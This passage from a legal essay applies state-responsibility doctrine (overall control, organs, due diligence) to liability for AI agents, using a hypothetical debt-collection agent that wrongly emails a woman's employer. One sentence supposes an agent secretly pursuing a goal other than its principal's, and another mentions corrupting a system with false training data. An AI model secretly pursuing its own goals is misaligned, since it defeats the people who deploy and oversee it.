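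Overall control therefore differs from effective control in more than its lower threshold. A sponsor may meet the test by shaping a group's activity for years without being involved in any particular raid, but joining in a single raid may not be enough.

A 2026 study of cyber proxies by Chatham House, a London research institute, considers Russia's use of hackers. It reports that lawyers generally accept overall control within the law of armed conflict, but that even there, financing or equipping hackers is not enough. The state must help organise the group's operations or give specific instructions for one of them. LockBit, a Russia-based group that rents out ransomware, would probably not satisfy Article 8. Overall control would not change that result if Russian officials have only tolerated the group, because tolerating a group involves neither equipping it nor planning its operations.

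Chatham House also reports calls for a lower threshold in cyberspace. The present rules date from a time when fighters could get tanks and guns mainly from governments, whereas a hacker can now buy an attack tool cheaply without any state's help. But this is a weak argument for overall control, because that test depends partly on equipping and will be harder to satisfy if a group no longer needs its sponsor's equipment. Chatham House expects any change to the rules to take years, and prefers to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers.

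### From armies to laboratories

The *Tadić* judges were thinking about armies, so their test applies to a software company only by analogy. Still, an AI agent needs a model to run on, and the model's developer influences the agent's behaviour far more than an arms dealer influences a soldier's.

A developer trains the model and may also write a behavioural specification, a document that describes how the model should act, including when to refuse a request and what to do if an instruction is unclear. The developer may issue updates after release. If it hosts the model, all the agent's decisions are computed on the developer's machines. Hosting is like supplying an army in the field. The specification and updates are more like standing orders, because they guide conduct in general without settling any particular operation.

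Suppose the laboratory in the invoice case trained its model to persist when it meets an obstacle, and wrote in the specification that agents should search the web for missing contact details. It hosts the model and revises it every month. Nobody at the laboratory has heard of the builder, so it did not have effective control over the email to the woman's employer. Under the overall control test, its ignorance would not matter, because it equipped the agent and its general guidance covered the step that went wrong.

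One objection is that *Tadić* expressly treats training as insufficient. But military training mostly gives a soldier skills he can use for any purpose, while training a model also shapes what it tends to do with its skills. Some of a developer's training is therefore closer to guidance than to equipment, and a court could reasonably count it towards the planning the test requires.

The objection that the laboratory and the agent have no common purpose is harder to answer. Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb commanders were fighting for the same territory, which is why the judges did not expect to find orders. The laboratory does not care whether the builder's customers pay. The laboratory influences how the agent works, but the builder decides what the agent works on, and helping to plan a campaign normally includes some say in its aims. A developer that builds a debt-collection agent and decides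 which debts it pursues first would be much closer to Belgrade's position than one that sells a general-purpose model.

The Court's worry about stretching responsibility too far is also more serious here. Yugoslavia would have answered for one army, while a developer might answer for every agent that runs on its model, including agents used for purposes it would have refused to support. A legislature could limit this by holding the developer responsible only for acts that its general guidance helped to produce. The developer might then answer for the careless web search but not for a user's decision to harass a debtor. That would be a new rule, because under *Tadić* a state with overall control of a group answers for whatever the group does.

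### One agent or a team

The two tiers create a difficulty for AI agents that rarely arises with militias. If a single AI agent counts as an individual, overall control does not apply to it, and the woman would need to show either a specific instruction to write to her employer or a later endorsement of the email. A literal reading of *Tadić* suggests that a single agent does count as an individual, because it has no members and no chain of command.

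A court that gave more weight to the reasons for the distinction than to the label could still apply overall control to a single agent. The judges relaxed the test for organised groups because members usually conform to the group's rules, so control over the leadership affects what members do. A trained agent also follows general rules that somebody else set, though imperfectly. It may carry out hundreds of actions in a week, and looking for an instruction behind each one makes as little sense as it does for an army.

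It might not have to go so far in a claim against the builder. His agent resembles the private detective, since he entrusted it with a specific and lawful task and it caused harm while performing that task. Under that part of *Tadić*, he could answer for the email without having ordered it. The example does not support a claim against the laboratory, which gave the agent no task.

A coordinated team of agents is easier to classify. Suppose the builder's system has a lead agent that assigns tasks and checks the results, one agent that finds addresses, another that drafts messages and a fourth that sends them. The team therefore has a hierarchy and rules. If the builder equipped it and set the plan for the week, his role is much like that of a state behind a militia, and every message the team sends could count as his act.

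Not every collection of agents is a team in this sense. A thousand copies of one model, each working for a different customer, have no common command even though they share their training. Agents that only exchange messages on an open forum probably don't qualify either. Chatham House says that hackers who organise only through open online communication would not count as an organised group when a court decides whether they are lawful combatants. Combatant status is a different legal question from attribution, but it also depends on an internal hierarchy.

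Applied literally, the two tiers could make the builder responsible for an email sent by a team of four agents but not for the same email sent by one agent working alone. Nothing about the harm justifies the difference, and the number of agents is a design choice that the user often cannot see. If lawmakers adopted overall control for AI, they would do better to make it depend on whether the principal's general guidance reliably shapes what the system does, however many agents it contains.

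### Supplying a model

Merely supplying a model should not satisfy the test. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model has equipped the buyer, perhaps with something the buyer could not have made, and is in roughly the same position as the states that armed the ANC. Sharing in the profits would not change this, because the developer would still have no role in organising or planning what the agents do.

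A developer that hosts its model comes closer to overall control, because it can change or withdraw the model. The *Tadić* judges gave such power more weight than the Court had in *Nicaragua*. When Yugoslavia appeared to cut off the Bosnian Serbs in August 1994, their leaders soon realised that they had little choice but to submit to Belgrade. The judges took this as a sign of how much control Belgrade had, but they used it to confirm other evidence that Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb army. A developer's ability to suspend a customer's account could likewise support a case for overall control, but it could not replace evidence that the developer guided the agent's work.

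The case is weakest for a developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can then use to run the model. Once others have copied them, the developer cannot update those copies or switch them off, and it may never learn who is using them. Its earlier training still influences every agent built on the model. But *Tadić* requires control over a group during its activity, and a sponsor that trained some fighters and then lost all contact with them would not have it. The answer could change if the developer went on to help a particular customer design and run its agents. (Whether such a rule would encourage companies to give up control is a separate problem.)

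### Responsibility that rises with autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, would make some of the same developers liable on different grounds. It proposes moving liability from users towards developers as AI agents become more autonomous. The brief is about tort law and does not invoke *Tadić*. Its model is British legislation on self-driving vehicles.

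Interface describes two statutes that change who is liable once a vehicle can drive without the person's control. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which covers civil liability, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident, such as the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers criminal liability, the person in charge of the vehicle is not liable for the way it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the companies behind the driving system.

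The brief proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how wide the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools. At the first two levels, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains largely liable. Liability starts to move towards developers at levels three and four, though elsewhere the brief leaves liability at level three with the user. At level five, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, developers bear more of the liability, and Interface suggests that strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, may be appropriate. "Developer" here includes companies that build the software around a model. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible with the model's maker, so that a victim does not have to work out which had the decisive influence.

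This would probably help the woman more than overall control would, because she would not need to prove that the laboratory helped to plan the agent's work. But the reasoning has a gap, because a user's loss of control does not necessarily give the developer more control, and a very autonomous agent may do things that neither of them directed. Interface answers that developers are often better placed to prevent harm, for example by requiring the user's approval before an agent spends money. That is a good reason to make developers pay or take precautions, but a weaker reason to attribute the agent's act to them.

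Interface admits that the comparison with vehicles is imperfect. Under the 2024 Act, the authorities must approve a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, so its user has some official assurance that it is safe. No comparable approval exists for AI agents. When Interface published the brief in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how well the scheme worked.

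The brief also warns against applying its principle too simply, because if less control always meant less liability, people could protect themselves by choosing the most autonomous agent available and ignoring it. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing and overseeing their agents carefully. The builder would still have to explain why he gave a highly autonomous agent access to his email and left it alone from Monday to Thursday, even if the laboratory paid most of the damages.

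## The case for treating the agent's acts as the principal's own

The effective control and overall control tests both apply where the sponsor and the wrongdoer are separate. A militia has its own commanders and its own reasons for fighting, so a court has to determine how much influence a government had over it. Some lawyers think this is the wrong starting point for an AI system, because there is no second actor between the principal and the act. In their view, a state that deploys an autonomous weapon attacks people with it just as it would with artillery, so a court needs no test of control to attribute the attack to the state.

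### What it means to be an organ

Under Article 4, the official conduct of a state's soldiers is the state's own because of their place in its organisation. International law applies no control test to them, so their conduct is the state's even if the defence minister knew nothing about it. Under the article, an organ includes "any person or entity" that has that status in the state's own law.

A government could abuse that definition by leaving a body off its official lists. The International Court of Justice therefore also treats a group as an organ if it acts in complete dependence on the state and is merely the state's instrument. The Court regards such cases as exceptional. The Contras failed the test in 1986, and the Bosnian Serb army failed it in 2007, partly because its leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy and so had some real independence. Complete dependence is harder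 to prove than effective control, but once it is proved, the state answers for everything the group does in its official role, and nobody has to examine each operation separately.

If a court applied the test to software by analogy, an AI agent would arguably come closer to complete dependence than any militia. It has no territory or money of its own, works through accounts others gave it, and stops running when it loses computing power. It chooses its own means, but so does a soldier on patrol. The Bosnian Serb leaders had different aims from Belgrade, which showed their independence, whereas an agent that picks a foolish way to collect a debt is still working towards the builder's goal. An agent that secretly pursued some other goal would be harder to describe as a mere instrument.

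Under Article 7, an organ's official conduct remains the state's even if the organ breaks its instructions. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from a Frenchman. When that failed, they took him to their barracks and later killed him elsewhere. Mexico was responsible even if the soldiers had disobeyed orders, because they wore uniform and used the barracks. Samuli Haataja discusses the case in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), along with two examples from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. A member of a military cyber unit who carries out an unlawful operation against orders still acts for the state, but one who uses the unit's systems to commit crimes for personal gain does not.

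That exception would rarely help a company, because an AI agent has no private life. A soldier can rob a shop while on leave, but whatever the agent does with the building firm's email account, it does while working for the firm. If the firm answered for its agent as a state answers for an organ, the email to the woman's employer would be the firm's act even if the owner had forbidden the agent to write to anyone except customers. (Article 7 does not cover militias and others who fall under Article 8, and their disobedience raises separate questions.)

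### The weapon as a tool

The simplest version of this position treats the machine as a tool in human hands. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) takes this view of "unintended engagements", the American military's term for strikes on targets that the operator of an autonomous weapon did not intend. The armed forces are organs of the state, so an attack they carry out is the state's attack, whatever weapon they use. If a missile's guidance fails and it hits a school, the strike is still the state's act. Gaeta thinks the same is true when a weapon selects its targets by machine learning.

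Gaeta's main argument is that attribution is a legal operation and does not depend on causes. Roberto Ago wrote in a report to the Commission that it had "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The law assigns to the state what people do when they perform its functions. Gaeta therefore considers it irrelevant whether a breach resulted from the weapon's own processing, provided that the people who deployed the weapon were performing a function of the state.

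Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also traces the system's conduct back to human beings, but she looks for a causal link between something a person did and the breach. The relevant conduct depends on the system. If a soldier uses object recognition as an aid while also watching the scene directly, the soldier's own conduct provides the link. An air defence system in automatic mode gives its operator so little time and information that the power to abort is almost meaningless, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. When a system only recommends targets, an operator who cannot evaluate the recommendations may follow them anyway, so Boutin again looks to the people who chose to adopt the system. All of these people are state organs, so the state answers for their conduct in each case.

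She is less sure about future machines that might be independent and perhaps even sentient, because their link to human conduct could be too weak. She suggests that a state might answer for such a machine directly under Article 8, as something acting under the state's direction or control, but she dislikes the idea because it treats the machine as an independent agent.

Gaeta replies that if the decision to deploy a weapon is a sufficient cause in the other cases, it should be sufficient here too. She also rightly rejects Boutin's suggestion that Article 7 could then cover the machine's excesses, since Article 7 does not apply to conduct under Article 8. Both criticisms are sound, but they make the disagreement look larger than it is. Boutin raises the problem only for speculative machines and concludes that state responsibility has no gap. For the weapons armies have now, the two approaches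 give the same result.

Boutin's and Gaeta's reasoning could differ when applied to a company. Under Boutin's, a court would look for the decision that contributed to the harm, such as a manager's choice to give the agent unrestricted use of the firm's email. Under Gaeta's, the court would only need to establish that somebody put the agent to work on the firm's business.

### Sparing the commander

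If the state answers only through a human official, that official may take the blame for a machine's mistake. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explores this with an imaginary army base. An armed group attacks a nearby village, and the villagers flee through the fields after dark, carrying machetes for protection. A fully autonomous defensive weapon at the base classes them as a threat and fires on them after they ignore the lights and audio warnings.

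Pacholska has no doubt that the state is responsible under existing law, because its commander chose to use such a weapon. But on this basis the state is responsible only if the commander acted wrongly, and he might face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She thinks this could be unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review and he had used it in the conditions for which it was tested.

Pacholska therefore proposes attributing the conduct of fully autonomous weapons directly to the state, by treating the weapons as "state agents" under the same rules as state organs. International law has no general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects, only special regimes for things such as satellites. But the Commission's commentary often mentions "organs or agents", and in 1949 the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts".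 The Court had human beings in mind, but Pacholska thinks the definition could extend to objects. She presents this as a proposed change to the law, and says it would not give the machine any moral or legal standing of its own.

The proposal would work quite well when applied to companies. A clerk who switches on an approved agent in the approved way has done nothing wrong. If the firm were responsible only when she had, the result would be either to blame her unfairly or to let the firm off. Attributing the agent's acts directly to the firm avoids both results.

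Treating an act as the principal's own does not settle whether it was wrongful. In another version of Pacholska's example, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group looks hostile, and he authorises the attack. She argues that an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind does not breach the rule against attacking civilians. Gaeta disagrees, and thinks such mistakes make no difference under many of the relevant rules. They disagree about what the duty requires, and would do so even if no AI had been involved. Similarly, a court could treat the email as the building firm's own act and still have to decide whether a mistaken accusation was unlawful.

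### Software as a legal entity

Haataja considers what would happen if a state gave software legal personality under its domestic law. The government might then try to avoid responsibility for a cyber attack by saying that a separate legal person had carried it out. He thinks this would fail, because the attribution rules depend on a body's factual connection to the state, whatever its status under domestic law, and human beings would still have to program the software and perhaps register it. He sees little conceptual difficulty in extending the rules to such an entity, even though their drafters were thinking of people.

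Like Gaeta, Haataja regards software without legal personality as a tool. His best example is Mayhem, the system that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Each system had to defend its own software and attack its rivals' without human help. Mayhem had to decide which weaknesses to repair and which to leave open, and its choices often surprised its developers. But they had given it its goal and the techniques it could use. In Haataja's view, such autonomy changes the link between people and software but doesn't break it.

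### Must a human being have done it?

The best textual argument against this position is the International Law Commission's remark that behind every act of a state there has to be a person who did something or failed to do it, and no human being chose to fire on the villagers. The usual reply is that a human being launched the attack. According to Gaeta, the act in every war crime of unlawful attack is directing, making or launching an attack, and a person always does that. The fact that the target turned out to be civilians is a separate circumstance, which may affect the person's guilt but does not change who acted.

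This reply is convincing for weapons, partly because the person's act is so similar to the act the law forbids. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon means to attack somebody. The owner of the building firm did not mean to accuse anybody, and asking for payment reminders is a different kind of act from making a false statement to a stranger's employer. One can still say that he set the agent to work and that the email was part of the work. But that argument relies on the relationship between owner and agent, not on the idea that a person performed the harmful act with a tool.

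Another objection is that autonomy defeats attribution. Pacholska cites a 2016 article by J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel for the view that a state cannot answer for a fully autonomous machine without direct and effective control over its conduct. Defenders of the organ rule can answer that this requirement is meant for actors outside the state. A soldier's conduct is attributed to the state whether or not a general had effective control over that soldier. This answer works only if the machine counts as a state organ, as the soldier does, and the critics dispute that. Defenders have an easier case if they argue that the machine has no separate interests or standing, rather than that its behaviour is really under control.

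Some writers would give causation and foreseeability a larger role. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes international law as relying increasingly on both to maintain accountability for AI-enabled cyber operations. The test it sets out is whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and then whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. This need not contradict Gaeta, because the post is mainly about the prohibition on the use of force, and she accepts that a particular duty like this one may require proof of causation. She claims only that attribution does not.

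### Contracts, chatbots and search summaries

Private law sometimes attributes a machine's output to the business behind it in much the same way. In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can enact if they wish. Between the parties to a contract, it explicitly attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. If a shop's software orders 10,000 chairs, the shop has ordered them. Under a separate provision, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that.

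Haataja reports that an earlier UNCITRAL note justified attributing an automated system's acts to its user on the ground that such systems can work only within structures people have programmed. The note suggested that the law might need a different approach once systems could modify their own instructions. The 2024 text still attributes a system's acts to the user by default. It would not help the woman in the invoice case, because she had no contract with anybody.

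In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a discount, which the airline then refused. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. The security expert Bruce Schneier discusses the case in *AI and Liability* (2026) and argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. He adds that if a company answered for its employees' mistakes but not for its software's, it would have a reason to replace the employees with software.

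The decision supports this position less than it first appears to. The tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as a separate actor, but it held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had taken every reasonable precaution could use the decision in its defence, whereas a state cannot escape responsibility for a soldier's conduct by showing that it trained him well.

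A German court went further in May 2026. Someone had searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The answer in the AI overview, a summary that appears with the search results, was yes. The overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices and as trapping customers in subscriptions, and linked it to unrelated companies. It cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

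The Munich court (LG München I, 2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes harm by its own conduct, from an indirect one, who contributes to harm caused by someone else. Search engines have usually counted as indirect interferers, which had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court instead treated Google as a direct interferer, for which fault is irrelevant. The overview used its own words and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

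Google argued that users could check the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. They also worried that if Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody might answer for a false claim that took some work to disprove. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the accusation. The argument about AI agents is similar, since their acts can be attributed only to a person.

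LG München I ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the injunction awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, which also reports that the court denied the overviews free speech protection because an algorithm produced them. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements without protecting them as Google's opinion, which fits Gaeta's view that attribution is a legal choice rather than a discovery about who really spoke. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way under different statutes, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

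Control was still part of the Munich court's reason for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. The judges said Google had to answer for them because it had introduced the AI and because only Google could influence the service and its algorithms. This is not effective control in the sense of *Nicaragua*, since Google did not control the content of any particular overview.

### Who fields the agent?

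For the simpler invoice case, in which the building firm installs and runs its own agent, this position gives the clearest answer so far. The email is the firm's act. Nobody has to decide whether the owner was supervising the agent on Thursday night, whether a goal is an instruction or whether one agent counts as an organised group. The woman can prove her case without knowing how the agent works, and the firm gains no legal advantage by choosing not to monitor it. This may seem harsh on a small business that bought a product in good faith, but the firm, unlike the woman, chose to let software write in its name.

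The answer is much less clear if the builder rents the agent. He gave it the task, but the rental company connected it to an email account and keeps it running, so each can say that the other deployed it. Schneier's rule points to whoever deploys the agent, while the UNCITRAL rule points to whoever uses it. Schneier meets the same problem in discussing a plan by Visa and OpenAI for personal agents that make purchases. He asks whether Visa will take responsibility if its AI buys something unwanted in a customer's name. His rule does not settle that, because one could describe the agent as Visa's or the customer's.

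Armies rarely face this difficulty, since a weapon normally has one state behind it, and a court applying Article 4 need not choose between the ministry that bought the weapon and the unit that fired it. The test of complete dependence does not help much either, because the builder's agent depends completely both on him for its task and on other companies for the means to carry it out. A court could attribute the email to both the builder and the rental company, but it would still need another rule to divide the cost between them.

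The problem did not arise in the Munich case because Google built, offered and ran the system itself. Vetrugno thinks the principle extends beyond search engines to every business that lets generative AI address the public on its behalf. That may be right, but it goes further than the court's reasoning. Schneier imagines a restaurant review site that publishes AI summaries. If the site bought the model from a laboratory, it would have chosen to offer the summaries but would have little influence over the algorithms. The argument that only one company could influence the system would then no longer apply.

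Developers that do not deploy their own models mostly escape responsibility, as do the programmers of autonomous weapons. Gaeta notes that a programmer usually works in peacetime, with no link to any particular war, and so in principle does not commit a war crime when the weapon fails. But she also cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical one. Suppose the laboratory's model regularly confuses people who share a name, and a thousand small firms use it to chase their debts. The laboratory would not answer for any of the emails, and each firm would answer for its own, although none of the firms could have found or repaired the flaw.

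## The case for due diligence

Attributing each email to the firm that sent it leaves out the laboratory, although only the laboratory can repair a flaw in its model. Under a due diligence approach, the laboratory would have its own duty to take reasonable steps against the harm. A court would ask what each company knew or should have known and what it could have done about it, rather than whose act the email was.

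Due diligence suits a product that several companies make together. More than one of them can be at fault for the same email, each for a different omission, so the court doesn't have to pick a single principal. A company that did all it reasonably could is not at fault, even if its product caused the damage.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

Lawyers usually trace the duty to *Corfu Channel*, an early judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1949). The court found that two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept and believed to be safe. The explosions killed sailors and badly damaged both ships. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 mines there.

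Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines but made little attempt to prove it, since Albania had no navy. Britain then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The Court found the evidence for this insufficient as well, and concluded that nobody knew who had laid the mines. Britain would have lost if Albania could be held responsible only for mines it had laid or had arranged for others to lay.

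The Court still held Albania responsible, because it inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about the mines. Every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Albania should have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching warships. The Court accepted that if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania might not have had time to issue a general notice. But a look-out post reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. The Albanian authorities attempted nothing in that time, and Albania owed Britain compensation.

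The judgment also limits the duty. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there. The state may still have to give an explanation, and it cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. By analogy, a laboratory would not be at fault merely because an agent ran on its servers. But if the woman in the invoice case complained, the laboratory could not reasonably answer, without checking its records, that it has no idea what its customers do.

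### Influence over the killers at Srebrenica

In *Corfu Channel* the danger lay in Albania's own waters. The Srebrenica killings took place outside Serbia, and the ICJ (2007) refused to attribute them to Serbia. It still held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent them. The Court described this as a duty of conduct and not of result, which means a state has to use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed.

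How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends largely on how much it can influence the people who may commit it. Its capacity to do so depends on its distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with those people, and what the law allows it to do. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. Its money and military support were not enough to make the genocide Serbia's own act, but they showed that Serbia could have tried to stop it.

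The duty to prevent begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. Bosnia had not proved that anyone told Belgrade about the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. That defeated its separate claim that Serbia was complicit, because an accomplice must give help with full knowledge of the crime. An obvious danger was enough for the duty to prevent. The European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had told President Milošević in Belgrade on 14 July 1995 that he was seriously concerned, and Milošević knew how much hatred there was in the region. Serbia could not show that it had taken any initiative to prevent the killings.

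Serbia claimed that it had been powerless. The Court found this hard to reconcile with Serbia's known influence. In any case, it did not matter whether Serbia's efforts would have been enough, because several states, each doing what it could, might together have prevented a genocide that one state could not. The same reasoning would be useful in a supply chain. A laboratory could not excuse its silence about a flaw by saying that a warning alone would have achieved little, if the rental company might have responded by restricting the agent's access to email.

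The Court expressly confined its ruling to the Genocide Convention and did not decide whether states have a general duty to prevent violations by others. The harm debt-collection software can do is far less grave than genocide, and nobody should expect the same effort to prevent it. But a legislature could borrow the structure of the duty, which begins when there are clear signs of danger and requires more of parties with more influence.

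### Sponsoring a mining company

A closer precedent for commercial activity is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, a 2011 advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a private company can mine only if a state sponsors it. The judges had to explain what the sponsoring state owes when the company breaks the rules.

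They saw due diligence as a compromise. It would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let the state reply only that private conduct is not attributable to it. A state that sponsors a company must therefore make its best possible efforts to ensure that the company complies, which includes adopting rules for the company and monitoring it.

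Precautions that are good enough now may not be once scientists know more, and riskier activities require stricter ones. The judges thought prospecting generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than extracting the minerals. By the same reasoning, a company would have to take more care over an agent that writes to strangers unsupervised than over one that only drafts messages for a clerk. A sponsor must also respond to plausible signs of danger while the scientific evidence is still incomplete. A laboratory under a similar duty could not wait for a conclusive study of how often its model confuses people before addressing the problem.

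ITLOS also held that a sponsoring state cannot meet its duty just by signing a contract with the mining company. Outsiders may never see the contract, so they would struggle to check whether the state had done its part, and they could not enforce the contract against the state. This conclusion rested partly on the treaty, which requires laws and administrative measures, but the practical reasons would also apply to an AI company that prohibits harassment in its terms of service and never enforces the prohibition.

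A sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable, even if the mining company causes serious damage. The judges rejected strict liability for this reason. If the same rule applied to AI companies, they would have a reason to spend money on precautions, which would protect them in court.

### Failing to regulate private companies

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to climate change, in an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly. Private businesses produce much of the world's greenhouse gas. The Court held that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The state is then responsible for its own omission, even though the emissions are not its own. It may also be responsible for encouraging emissions, for example by licensing fossil fuel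 exploration or subsidising production.

The Court also accepted that a state can be responsible for its own breach even though many others have contributed to the same harm. Otherwise, every large emitter could have blamed the others. The companies behind an AI agent could try a similar defence. The opinion is a good argument against allowing it, but does not show what regulating AI agents properly would involve. Governments can measure their climate efforts against decades of scientific assessments and several treaties, but they have much less to measure against for AI agents.

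### A breach without compensation

A victim can prove a failure of due diligence and still receive no compensation. Bosnia won its claim at the ICJ that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, but Serbia owed it no compensation. The Court could find a breach without deciding whether Serbia's efforts would have worked, but compensation required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the harm. The Court could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty, so it decided that a formal declaration of the breach was the appropriate remedy.

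The difference in the facts helps explain why Albania did have to pay. A warning would have given the British captains a chance to turn back, and they had every reason to take it. At Srebrenica, pressure from Belgrade would have worked only if General Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army, gave in to it. The American general Wesley Clark testified that Milošević told him he had warned Mladić not to do it and Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied saying so. Causation is easier to prove when the missing precaution would have acted directly on the danger than when it depended on somebody else's response.

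In the invoice case, if the rental company had limited the agent to addresses on the builder's customer list, the email could not have gone to the woman's employer. Further testing by the laboratory might or might not have revealed that the model confuses one person with another. The woman could therefore have a good claim for compensation against the rental company and a poor one against the laboratory, even if the laboratory had been more careless than the company.

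ITLOS similarly required proof that the sponsor's own failure caused the damage, and refused to presume causation. In its climate opinion, the ICJ kept the causal test from *Bosnian Genocide* but thought judges could apply it flexibly. It considered causation harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible.

The victim is even worse off if everyone was careful. ITLOS recognised that a mining company might cause damage it could not afford to pay for, even though its sponsor had done everything required. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder, but the judges disagreed and suggested a trust fund instead. In seabed mining, however, the company bears the main liability, so a fund would be needed only when the company could not pay or had done nothing unlawful. An AI agent can never pay, so if due diligence were the only rule, the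 victim would bear every loss that occurred despite reasonable care. This is the best reason for combining due diligence with a rule of attribution, or with insurance or a compensation fund.

### What governments owe to people abroad

*Corfu Channel* is most directly relevant to governments that have AI companies on their territory. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires a state to take care when it allows companies to develop or deploy AI agents there. The state would have to try to prevent or reduce harm to other states, and to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or is misused. Human rights treaties also require a state to protect people within its borders, and arguably beyond them, from violations by private parties.

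Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for conduct online. In 2015 a group of United Nations experts recommended that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but presented this as a voluntary norm. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of customary law on the subject. Supporters of a binding rule reply that *Corfu Channel* already covers any use of territory, so nobody needs to prove a separate rule for computers.

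Whether the duty covers non-physical harm is also disputed. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that may cause it through their physical consequences, such as a chemical leak. An agent that empties bank accounts or spreads a false rumour about an election would fall outside them. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reads the general duty more broadly. It requires serious adverse consequences for another state but not physical damage, so severe economic harm could be enough. This reading makes more sense for software, which can shut down a payment system without damaging anything physical. But even on this reading, one woman's lost job is probably too small a harm, and the duty would become relevant only if agents were making such mistakes on a large scale.

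Proposals for what careful governments should do are fairly specific. Just Security recommends testing agents before and after release, detecting failures, limiting what agents can do, and keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions. The lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias suggest technical limits for autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software that carries out operations in computer networks without real-time human control. They would have such software shut down after a fixed time or when a critical safety feature degrades, and act only above a minimum level of accuracy. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, already had limits of this kind. It was designed to act only where it found particular industrial software, and had an expiry date.

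Some of these lawyers also argue that a state that supplies such software to another state's armed forces should monitor how they use it and stop supplying it if the use is unlawful. They base this on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the laws of war, so the argument applies to armed conflict. A company with a similar duty would have to keep track of its customers after the sale.

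In the International Law Blog post on AI-enabled cyber operations, Nuno Marques argues that if a state deploys a system without adequate testing or supervision, harm from the system's predictable behaviour is foreseeable, which could weaken the state's defence. He would also treat harm as foreseeable if an attacker corrupted the system by a well-known method, such as feeding it false training data. Only an unprecedented or highly sophisticated attack might break the chain of causation. Marques is discussing systems that states deploy, but the argument is at least as strong for a laboratory, which usually knows more than its customers about how its models fail.

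The woman would still have no simple way to recover her wages from a foreign government, because she would normally need her own government to bring an international claim for her. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the remaining gaps.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply a form of due diligence to companies. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not binding, but they separate a company's possible connections to a harm more carefully than the tests for militias do:

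- A company that causes the harm through its own activities should stop it and help to put it right.
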